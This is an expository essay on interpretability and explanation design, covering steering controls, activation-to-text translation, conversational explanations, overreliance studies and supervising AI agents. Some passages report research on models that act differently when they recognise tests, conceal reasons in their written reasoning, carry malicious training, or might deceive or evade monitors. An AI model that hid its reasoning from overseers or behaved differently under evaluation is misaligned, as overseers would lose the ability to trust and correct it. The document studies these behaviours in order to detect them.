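The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst controls. The TalkTuner tests showed a milder version of this gap, as did the hazard classifier of Basu and colleagues, which detected far more than steering could fix. A dashboard bar may therefore be accurate even if dragging it does little or does harm, so the designer has to test reading and steering separately.

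Increasing the steering strength didn't solve the problem, because with every method the answers then followed the request less well. Training a direction only for steering didn't guarantee success either, and one method that did so scored just 0.026.

Prompting had a bigger lead on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while sparse autoencoders stayed below 0.2 on both. Two small models from 2024 are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up as models get better at following instructions.

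Jørgensen and Hansen argue that poor labels largely caused the weak results of sparse autoencoders. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tag posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag. They then clamped the best matches in Gemma 2 9B. On several sites, the average score came close to the score of about 0.6 that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA on this model, though prompting still did better.

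This comparison somewhat favors sparse autoencoders. The tags named common, simple topics, and prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts. LoRA might have too, but Jørgensen and Hansen reused its old score, which was measured on a different set of concepts. Their result shows that better labels help a lot, but doesn't establish that these features steer as well as fine-tuning.

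Steering had nearly caught up with prompting at including the concept in an answer, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering an exercise in "controlled damage" to the model and for that reason consider it less useful in finished products.

A designer can use different methods for reading and control. The bank's chatbot could use a probe to display the estimate of a customer's education, then add a sentence such as "The customer has a degree" to the prompt when she drags the bar. The control would be just as simple for her and would probably have fewer side effects. The bank would still need to test whether the added sentence works, because even prompting averaged less than half of the maximum score in AxBench.

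### When a control inside the model is worth having

A reading of the model's internals can show users something they would not have thought to mention. The man who got suggestions for dresses could have typed that he was a man, but he first had to know that the model's estimate of his gender was wrong. Five TalkTuner participants also preferred the buttons to writing prompts. One didn't want to retype all her information in every conversation.

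Changing a model's internals can help when an instruction would interfere with what the user wants to find out. Researchers wanted to see how Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts when it doesn't recognise a test. Writing "this is not a test" in the prompt could itself have looked like part of a test, so they instead subtracted the direction linked to recognising tests from the model's activations, which left the prompt unchanged.

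Internal controls may also suit narrow restrictions. Wu and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders gave one of the best available trade-offs for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) in its code. Wu and colleagues also note that users can get round prompts and fine-tuning with jailbreaks, inputs designed to defeat a model's restrictions. A chatbot's user can't edit a steering vector that the operator applies, but only testing can show whether a clever prompt could outweigh it.

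Orgad and colleagues propose that such controls should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and leave the model's other abilities intact. To test the education bar, the bank could compare it with a one-line instruction on 200 real questions. It would count how many answers reached the right level of detail and how many contained a wrong interest rate or left out a deadline. If the bar didn't clearly win, the instruction would be the better choice because it would cost the bank less and be easier to check.

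Another obstacle is that most of these methods need access to a model's weights and activations, so customers of a closed commercial chatbot can use an internal control only if the company provides one. Orgad and colleagues add that people outside the field rarely have the expertise to use the methods, and have little reason to learn them when simpler ones exist.

### Translating activations into words

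A dashboard like TalkTuner shows only the properties its designers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs can reveal unexpected ones, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these tools "don't speak for themselves". Newer methods therefore translate activations into words. Translating activations is different from asking a chatbot to explain its own answer, which Chen and colleagues considered too unreliable.

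One method produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a tiny change to an activation would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and later ones, and average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\geq t$$

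Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's activation at token $t'$. The lens reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step, which scores every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

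Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

A word on the list is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the activation. The researchers can swap the strengths of two words' directions, leave the rest of the activation alone and see whether the answer changes to match. They can also remove a word's direction. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those words' directions brought out new harmful behaviour, so the original answers would have given a user too favourable a picture of the model.

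The lists are far from complete. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it has no entry for many phrases, such as "missed payment". Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The lens also covers only what the model is ready to put into words. Anthropic notes in its summary that these representations are not involved in most of what a language model does, such as using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

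Other methods produce whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models given extra training to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, and the program inserts the recorded activations at the placeholders. A bank employee could ask, "Does this customer seem to be in financial difficulty?" without choosing a feature or knowing what a probe is.

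The answer may sound convincing even if the oracle made little use of the activations, because the oracle can also generate an answer from the question and its general knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates whether such explanations reflect information inside the examined model. To check an answer, a designer can ask the same question with activations from an unrelated conversation. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't come from the activations.

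An oracle can also miss information in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and distinguishes a concept's presence in the activations from an oracle's ability to put it into words. An oracle's output that the activations show no sign of deception therefore doesn't by itself rule deception out.

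When an oracle gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell whether the error came from interpreting the activations or from reasoning about that interpretation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates these steps. One model turns the activation into text without access to any question, and a second answers questions using only that text. If the answer misses a missed payment, the first model is at fault when the text omits the payment, and the second is at fault when the text includes it. The first model initially did worse than existing methods, but outperformed the best of them after training on comparisons between better and worse texts.

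*Natural language autoencoders* have a check built into their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them as a way to get descriptions without labelled examples. One language model describes an activation $h$ in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between $h$ and the rebuilt version $\hat h$:

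$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

Training encourages completeness, because a description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, but it does much less for soundness. A false detail doesn't raise the error if the second model ignores it, and the two models could come to use ordinary words as a private code. So even when the error is low, a person who reads the description may not learn something true.

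The claims in a description therefore need checking by other means. In their safety audits, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate what the descriptions suggested. They also gave the descriptions to AI agents trying to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This result supports using the descriptions as leads for investigation, but doesn't show how many of their sentences were true.

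Descriptions could in principle become controls too. A user might change "the customer left school early" to "the customer has a degree" and have the second model turn both versions into activations. Subtracting the original version's activations from the edited version's would give a direction to add to the first model's activations, so nobody would need to label a slider. The designer would still have to check that the edit changes the answer as intended, leaves the rest of the answer intact, and works better than putting the same sentence in the prompt.

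## Revealing detail in stages and getting users to check it

A sentence about a model's activations is easier to read than 5,120 numbers, but it only helps people who read it and check whether it is true. The same goes for a loan officer's table of factors. Designers can demand less of readers by using *progressive disclosure*, which means showing a little at first and letting people open the rest. They then have to decide which details people can safely skip.

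### What the first screen must show

Take the applicant whose three largest contributions all favoured approval while 97 small ones tipped the total to −0.35. The bank could arrange the officer's explanation like this:

| Where it appears | Contents |
|---|---|
| First screen, always | The total, the approval threshold and five factors that add up to the total, including the combined weight of the small features |
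| First screen, when it applies | A warning that such applicants are rare in the training data, that the model has no input for something in the file, or that the explanation matches the model poorly here |
| On request | The small features one by one; the score with a different figure; definitions; similar past applicants |

A fact can go behind a click if something on the first screen shows the officer when to click. For example, an officer who sees "57 small features of past borrowing: −2.85" and finds the deduction surprising can open it. An officer who saw only the three favourable contributions would have no reason to look for 97 others.

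Systems should show warnings without requiring a click, because people don't ask about problems they don't suspect. Suppose a warning would change the officer's decision on 50 files out of 1,000, and officers open the details on one file in ten without knowing which ones matter. They would see about five of the 50 warnings. Sokol and Flach (2020) similarly recommend in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that a system explicitly state the limitations and caveats of its explanations.

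### Experiments that added detail step by step

More detail can make a system look worse, sometimes for good reason. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a program that rates how positive a piece of writing is on a scale from 0 to 100. It adds up weights for 600 words, and its rating differs from the writer's own mood rating by about 16 points on average. One version showed only a coloured gauge, while the other also coloured each word according to its weight. In the first study, 100 people tried both versions. They expected the more detailed one to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the coloured words were distracting and upset the rules of thumb they had formed.

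After a second study, Springer and Whittaker suggested starting with simplified feedback that hides potential errors while people work out roughly how the system behaves. Starting with less detail is reasonable, but hiding errors is risky. A program that weighs words separately would give "happy" the same weight in "not happy", and someone who saw the word in green could spot the fault. Hiding it does little harm in a mood diary, but a loan officer needs to know about a fault like that before making a decision.

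Giving people a higher-level explanation before the details of single cases could also help them build more accurate mental models, according to research by Nourani and colleagues cited in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies.

*Making SHAP Rap*, by Chromik, tested a lending prototype whose main screen showed a heat map of feature attributions and a set of box plots. Users had to hover over these to read explanations in plain sentences. Sixteen people explored the prototype for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Six participants did worse than random guessing would on average. People found the screen overwhelming at first, several praised the sentences, and one asked for a summary of each request. Perhaps the sentences should have come before the plots, but the study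 tested only this version.

In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020), 30 people who worked in or studied data science judged whether a model had correctly predicted kidney injury in 12 hospital patients. Half the predictions were wrong. For each patient, the first screen showed a feature attribution. The second added a curve showing how the prediction would change with the most important input variable. The third added another attribution and another curve. Participants could revise their answer each time.

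| | First screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| "I don't know" | 12.8% | 5.2% |
| Answers given as definite | 23.1% | 35.3% |

Some of the improvement came from people answering "I don't know" less often. Excluding those answers, accuracy rose from about 60% to 69%. Everyone saw the screens in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so a second and third look at the same screen might also have helped. But accuracy fell on one patient after the second screen and on another after the third. Of the 21 people who commented on drawbacks, 15 mentioned the effort of analysing so many explanations.

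### Answering follow-up questions

Layers work only if the designer can guess what people will want to open. A system that answers questions lets users decide more of this themselves. Sokol and Flach built one that explains a decision tree through counterfactuals, which users can adjust. For instance, an applicant can rule out advice about changing jobs or ask "What if?" about a different income. The designer then doesn't have to model each person's knowledge in advance. However, a determined user can extract the model by asking enough questions, and lenders have the same worry about offering many routes to approval.

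TalkToModel answers typed questions about models that work on tables of data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it does this:

1. A language model translates the question into a small command language. "What would happen to these predictions if we increased BMI by 10?" becomes commands to select the patients, add 10 to each one's body mass index and run the disease model.
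2. A program runs the commands.
3. The program puts the results into a prewritten sentence.

In the example, the share of patients over 30 who are predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user then asks how important BMI is "for the over thirty group", the program can reuse its earlier selection of those patients. The figures come from running the disease model, so the language model can't make them up.

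TalkToModel can still translate a user's question into the wrong commands, and the user then gets a true answer to a different question. The best version produced exactly the right commands for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, and for fewer when the question combined commands in an unfamiliar way. TalkToModel's replies restate what they cover, such as "on data with age greater than 30", which can help users notice a mistranslation.

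The program also chooses which feature attribution to show. It adds random noise to the features that each method ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes:

$$\text{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the top $k$ features and 0 for the rest, so the noise $\epsilon_n$ affects only the top ones. The program adds up the results for different values of $k$ and picks the method with the highest total, since disturbing features that matter should change the output more. The chosen attribution is the best of those available by that measure, but it may still be poor.

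Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Forty-five health workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning answered five questions with each tool.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions health workers answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Questions the machine-learning group answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
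| Accuracy on those questions | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question, both groups | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

Health workers answered about 79% of questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions are counted as wrong. Nearly half of their dashboard mistakes came from two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer those, they had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the features. This is a drawback of putting detail behind clicks, because people may open the wrong layer without noticing.

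These were look-up questions, such as whether glucose matters more than age for patient 49. The study shows that conversation helps people find facts about a model. It didn't test whether they notice when the model is wrong.

### Giving up completeness for conversation

TalkToModel responds to users' questions, but a language model could also work out what its user doesn't understand and bring it up. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes this and calls it *agentic interpretability*. Over many turns, the model builds a picture of what the user knows and uses it to help the user understand the model better. The paper compares the model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student learns. In one imagined case, a chess program finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play,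 and sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability.

The proposal accepts a loss of completeness, because a conversation may miss behaviour that neither side raises. The method also depends on a cooperative model, so Kim and colleagues consider inspecting the model's internals a better fit for high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive. They suggest that researchers could combine the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its activations, and checking its account against what the intervention did. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with evidence that the researchers control.

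Even a cooperative model that adapts its explanations to the user could leave out a warning because it estimates that the user wouldn't understand it. In the TalkTuner study, a chatbot's estimate of a user could similarly make its answers worse. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's estimate of the user may have unwanted effects. They also suggest a written report at the end of the conversation, like the minutes of a meeting. A bank could include a fixed list of warnings in every report to guard against the worst omissions.

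### Conversation can make wrong answers more convincing

The most direct test of whether conversation improves decisions had discouraging results. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each of ten applications, people first decided alone, then saw a prediction from a model that was 70% accurate and could change their decision. One group saw only the prediction. Four other groups could also explore five types of explanation, each through a different interface: a dashboard, a chatbot with fixed menus, a menu chatbot that also compared the model's reasons with the user's own, or a chatbot powered by GPT-4.

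| | Overall accuracy | Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Menu chatbot with comparison | 64% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Every explanation interface increased overreliance, and the GPT-4 chatbot increased it significantly more than the dashboard. People using the GPT-4 chatbot spent nearly three times as long as those who saw only the prediction, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. They also had the poorest understanding of which features influenced the model's predictions. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, partly because people with explanations also accepted correct advice more often. That increase was significant only for the basic menu chatbot, compared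 with the prediction alone.

He and colleagues suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which being given an explanation makes people think they understand something better than they do. The GPT-4 condition was added later and was not part of the preregistered plan. The model was wrong on only about three of the ten applications, so each person contributed few cases to the middle column. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the drop appeared with all four interfaces.

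Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave people a better chance to notice errors. They trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data so that some of its curves would look implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in high winds. Forty-two people practised with the curves and feedback, helped by either a chatbot or a fixed page of questions and answers. They then made predictions without help. Both groups were more accurate than the model, with average errors of about 101 rentals for the chatbot group and 98 for the question-and-answer group, compared with 121 for the model. The two groups were about equally good at identifying where the model went wrong.

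Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this result, but 42 people are too few to establish that. Their figures are compatible with the chatbot reducing the average error by about 10 rentals or increasing it by about 15. The preliminary study also had no group without help, so the practice and feedback may have produced all the improvement. Still, a page of common questions costs much less to build and check than a chatbot, so a bank should probably try it first.

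Giving people more control over an explanation has similar limits. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, a 2026 laboratory study by Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 64 non-experts generated counterfactuals for a classifier. One group could exclude features and set how much each remaining one counted. For the other participants, the settings stayed fixed or the system varied them at random. Unlike many earlier comparisons, this one gave every group equivalent information. The groups understood the classifier equally well, but the group that could change the settings reported the most mental demand and frustration. Some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to interaction may have come from the extra information it gave people.

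### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to get because it needs no probe or dictionary of features. It reads like a person's working, so people are tempted to treat it as a record of how the model reached the answer.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and the open model DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

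Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint played no part. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the hint decided an answer, and that the model never mentions hints it didn't use. With a disclosure rate of 25%, reading the text and finding no mention lowers that chance only to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.75}{0.5\times 0.75+0.5}\approx 43\%$$

An explanation can also be false. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain how it did so. It described the school method of carrying the one. Their attribution graph showed that one path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. In 2026, readouts of activations also revealed words that the model never wrote.

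Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. Its text is then more likely to include the steps that matter, though it may still omit others.

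A user can get more from such text by treating each step as a claim to check. If a chatbot says that a fee doesn't apply because of clause 12, the user can read clause 12, which can show whether the answer is right regardless of how the model reached it. To find out whether the customer's stated opinion swayed the answer, the user can rerun the prompt without the opinion, which is a better test than reading the reasoning. Asking for reasons on both sides may also help, as in the two-sided format from the 2026 comparison described earlier.

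### Why people skip explanations

All of these checks take time. Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* (2002) proposed the attention investment model to explain how people approach programming, which he took to include setting a video recorder or recording a keyboard macro. Someone who records a macro spends attention now in the hope of saving it later. If the macro fails, for example on a line of a different length, that attention is wasted. People face the same choice when they decide whether to open an explanation.

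Let $p$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the time an error would cost, $d$ the chance that reading the explanation exposes the error, and $t$ the time it takes to read. The average saving is

$$p\,d\,L-t$$

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong and each error wastes 20 minutes. A perfect check ($d=1$) saves 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute on average. A three-minute explanation therefore takes two minutes more than it saves, so it is sensible for users to skip it. If the explanation exposes only 60% of errors, it is worth reading only if that takes less than 36 seconds.

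The bank can make checking worth the time by directing users to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a warning marks 100 outputs out of 1,000 and catches 30 of the 50 errors. A marked output then has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a perfect check saves six minutes on average. Reading three-minute explanations for all 1,000 outputs would take 3,000 minutes and save 1,000, while reading only the marked ones would take 300 minutes and save 600. Twenty errors would still get through, so this works only where the bank can tolerate them.

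The formula includes only losses to the reader. If an officer wrongly refuses a loan, most of the loss falls on the applicant, and an officer with a long queue has little reason to spend three minutes preventing it. The bank therefore has to include the applicant's loss when it decides how much time officers get for each file. The formula also leaves out learning. A clerk who learns from one explanation that the complaint sorter misreads "stolen" can use that on hundreds of later complaints.

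People rarely do this calculation explicitly, and they may badly misjudge how often a system is wrong. But Springer and Whittaker cite a study of Google's search suggestions in which users felt that explanations took more effort than they were worth. The model would predict this, because errors in search suggestions have almost no consequences.

### Making the check easier than the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this cost-benefit account in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the task was harder, so that working without the explanation took more effort, people given explanations used them and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw only predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. A bonus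 for correct answers reduced overreliance. In the last study, people gave up some of their payment for an AI with easier explanations, which suggests they were weighing effort against reward.

Vasconcelos et al. conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, so designers may be able to reduce it by making checking easier. However, mazes suit this approach unusually well, because finding a route through a large maze is slow, while checking that a highlighted route doesn't cross a wall is quick.

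*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone making a decision with an AI's advice only as far as it lets them verify the answer. It isn't enough for the explanation to be readable or to describe how the model reasons. Fok and Weld think this accounts for the disappointing results of many experiments, and that most decisions don't let people verify the answer easily, whatever the explanation.

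Their argument fits the loan experiment by He and colleagues. People could learn that a short credit history lowered an applicant's score, but this didn't let them check whether the applicant would repay. The argument does not apply to every explanation, because a refused applicant can use a counterfactual without judging whether the refusal was right.

People can often verify something a forecast depends on, even when nobody can verify the forecast itself. The officer can check in a minute whether the missed payment belongs to this applicant, though not whether a 24% chance of default is right. The explanation should therefore link each factor to the record behind it. A link from "missed payment" to the credit report would probably help the officer more than another paragraph about how the model weighs missed payments.

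### Making people think first

Some people won't check an answer even when checking is easy, because accepting it is easier. *Cognitive forcing functions* are prompts or obstacles that make people think before they accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people who chose which ingredient to replace to lower a meal's carbohydrates. People had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it.

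These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing only the suggestion and an explanation, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a bank that used such prompts might help its most reflective officers more than the ones who need help.

Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people will judge independently either. Everyone in the experiment by He and colleagues made an initial decision, and people who saw explanations still gave up correct answers more often than people who didn't. The chatbot that compared its reasons with the user's resembled a forcing function, but it did no better than the ordinary menu chatbot. Making an estimate first had a more encouraging result in the third apartment experiment. A first answer may help most when people have a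 good reason to keep it.

These prompts take time and annoy officers, so a bank shouldn't put one on every file. It could ask officers to decide before seeing the model's recommendation only on files that carry a warning, plus a small random sample of the rest. The bank could use the random sample to measure how often officers change a correct decision to match the model, and to check whether the warnings are missing errors. User satisfaction would be a poor measure of success, because people may prefer the version that lets them avoid thinking through the decision.

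### Supervising an agent that works for hours

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions, such as editing files, running programs or filling in forms. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions to update the bank's complaint sorter. A supervisor who spent 15 seconds reading each action before approving it would need 100 minutes, and would probably give the later ones less thought.

The attention formula shows where that time should go. With invented figures and perfect checks:

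| Action | Chance it is wrong | Cost of an error | Longest check worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 1% | 1 minute | 0.6 seconds |
| Edit code | 5% | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Delete customer records | 1% | 40 hours | 24 minutes |

The supervisor should check a deletion before it happens, but can review edits together at the end, preferably with automatic tests to speed up the review. A log entry is enough for files the agent only opened.

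Reading an agent's plan in advance takes little effort, but it isn't enough. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with agents on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making card payments. The agents wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. They worked well when the plan was good and people took part in the execution where necessary, but people also wrongly trusted plans that only looked plausible. A plan may include the step "pay the invoice" without showing that the agent has the wrong account number, which the user can see only at the payment step.

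If something goes wrong, the supervisor has to find where. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five developers, who had trouble locating errors in long conversations between agents. It presents a tool that gives an overview of the run and lets users go back to an earlier message, edit it and restart from there. A study with 14 participants highlighted the value of these restarts. Restarting lets the supervisor test whether a suspected message caused the failure, but it can't undo a payment that has already left the account.

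People seem less likely to approve every step as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. The attention investment model would predict this from people who have learned where errors occur, but usage records alone can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

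The first screen after a run should therefore list what the agent changed, what it couldn't finish, which tests failed or never ran, and anything it did outside the task or can't reverse. The software that records the agent's actions should compile this list, because a summary by the agent is another piece of written reasoning and may leave out the step that matters. The full log can open on request, with a link from each item to the relevant action. A supervisor can then check whether the tests passed by opening the results, which takes a few seconds and, unlike asking the agent, doesn't depend on its account.

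## Testing whether users act better

An explanation can be true and easy to read and still make people's decisions worse, so its designer has to test whether it helps. For a list of an agent's changes, this means finding out whether supervisors catch more mistakes with the list than without it. The designer also has to test whether the five factors help a loan officer make better decisions and whether the repayment target helps an applicant do so.

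### Running the test

For the bank's loan officers, the test could go in this order:

1. **State the action.** "Officers override wrong credit scores" is a claim that a test can refute. "Officers understand the model" is too vague.

2. **Choose the comparisons.** Some officers see the score alone, so that the bank doesn't credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the score. Others get the score and a simpler tool, such as a link to the credit report. The bank should also work out how well an officer would do by accepting every score.

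3. **Include cases where the model is wrong.** If every score in the test is right, the winner will be whichever version persuades officers to agree most often.

4. **Measure the outcome of the action.** For officers, this means separate counts of right scores accepted and wrong ones overridden, as in the test of length. For a refused applicant, it means checking whether the lender approves her after she follows the advice. If a clerk corrects the complaint sorter, the bank should see how well the sorter files new complaints.

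5. **Measure time and effort.** An explanation that helps officers catch one more error in every 1,000 files may not be worth three extra minutes on each.

Explanations that lead to equally good decisions can still differ in how much effort they demand from users. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a small study of medical diagnosis with a conversational AI, the explanation's format did not significantly affect accuracy, but people found decision trees the least demanding of the four formats and flowcharts the most. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes studies in which explanations, particularly several types at once, increased mental load or slowed people down.

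### When accuracy rises and people catch fewer errors

Suppose officers judge 200 yes-or-no cases with help from a model that gets 160 right. Because each case has only two answers, an officer who overrides a wrong answer from the model always gets the case right.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 160 | 150 | 155 |
| Wrong answers overridden, out of 40 | 10 | 6 |
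| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 160 (80%) | 161 (80.5%) |
| Share of the model's errors caught | 25% | 15% |

With explanations, accuracy rises by half a point, but officers catch fewer of the model's errors. They accept 189 of the 200 answers, compared with 180 without explanations. They are also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 94% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and explanations narrow that gap from 19 points to 12.

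Whether the explanations are worth having depends on what each kind of mistake costs. They prevent five mistaken overrides but let through four more of the model's errors. If overriding a right answer costs $c_o$ and accepting a wrong one costs $c_a$, the explanations reduce the total cost only when

$$5c_o>4c_a,\quad\text{or}\quad c_a<1.25\,c_o$$

If a mistaken override costs the bank £500 and an accepted error costs £1,000, the officers' mistakes cost £35,000 without explanations and £36,500 with them, even though the officers are more accurate with explanations.

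With only 40 wrong answers, a drop from ten catches to six could easily be chance. The rule of thumb for sample size used earlier, $16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, also works for shares if $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$. To detect a difference between 25% and 15%, with $p$ at about 0.2, the bank needs

$$\frac{16\times 0.2\times 0.8}{0.1^2}=256$$

wrong answers for each version. If the model is wrong one time in five, that means 1,280 cases per version. The bank would need even more if each officer judges many cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

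The bank could save time by making half of the test cases wrong. It would then have to weight the results to match normal work. If $a$ is the share of right answers that officers accept and $b$ the share of wrong ones they override, their accuracy at work would be

$$0.8a+0.2b$$

But officers who find an error in every other file may become more suspicious than they would be at work, and weighting can't correct for that.

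Recent experiments show why it matters to count reliance on right and wrong predictions separately. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they saw explanations, but accuracy didn't meaningfully change. An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages.

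*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It measured the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. Explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it came in parts. Explanations didn't measurably reduce how often people rejected wrong advice, but the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

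### Why trust, satisfaction and prediction are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they like an explanation, or testing whether they can predict the model's output, is easier than testing their decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared these shortcuts with real decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

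In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a test of simulatability. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Judging the meals** | | |
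| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people made real decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs. A designer who relied on satisfaction or trust would have picked the explanation with which people missed more errors. A designer who relied on the prediction task would have seen no difference in performance.

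Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different results because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but can judge a meal by simply accepting the AI's recommendation. A prediction task therefore makes people use the explanation more diligently than they may at work. The apartment experiments showed that even people who learn to predict a model may not question it.

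Explanations helped overall in this study. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. However, anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation also relied on only about three errors per person for each kind, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

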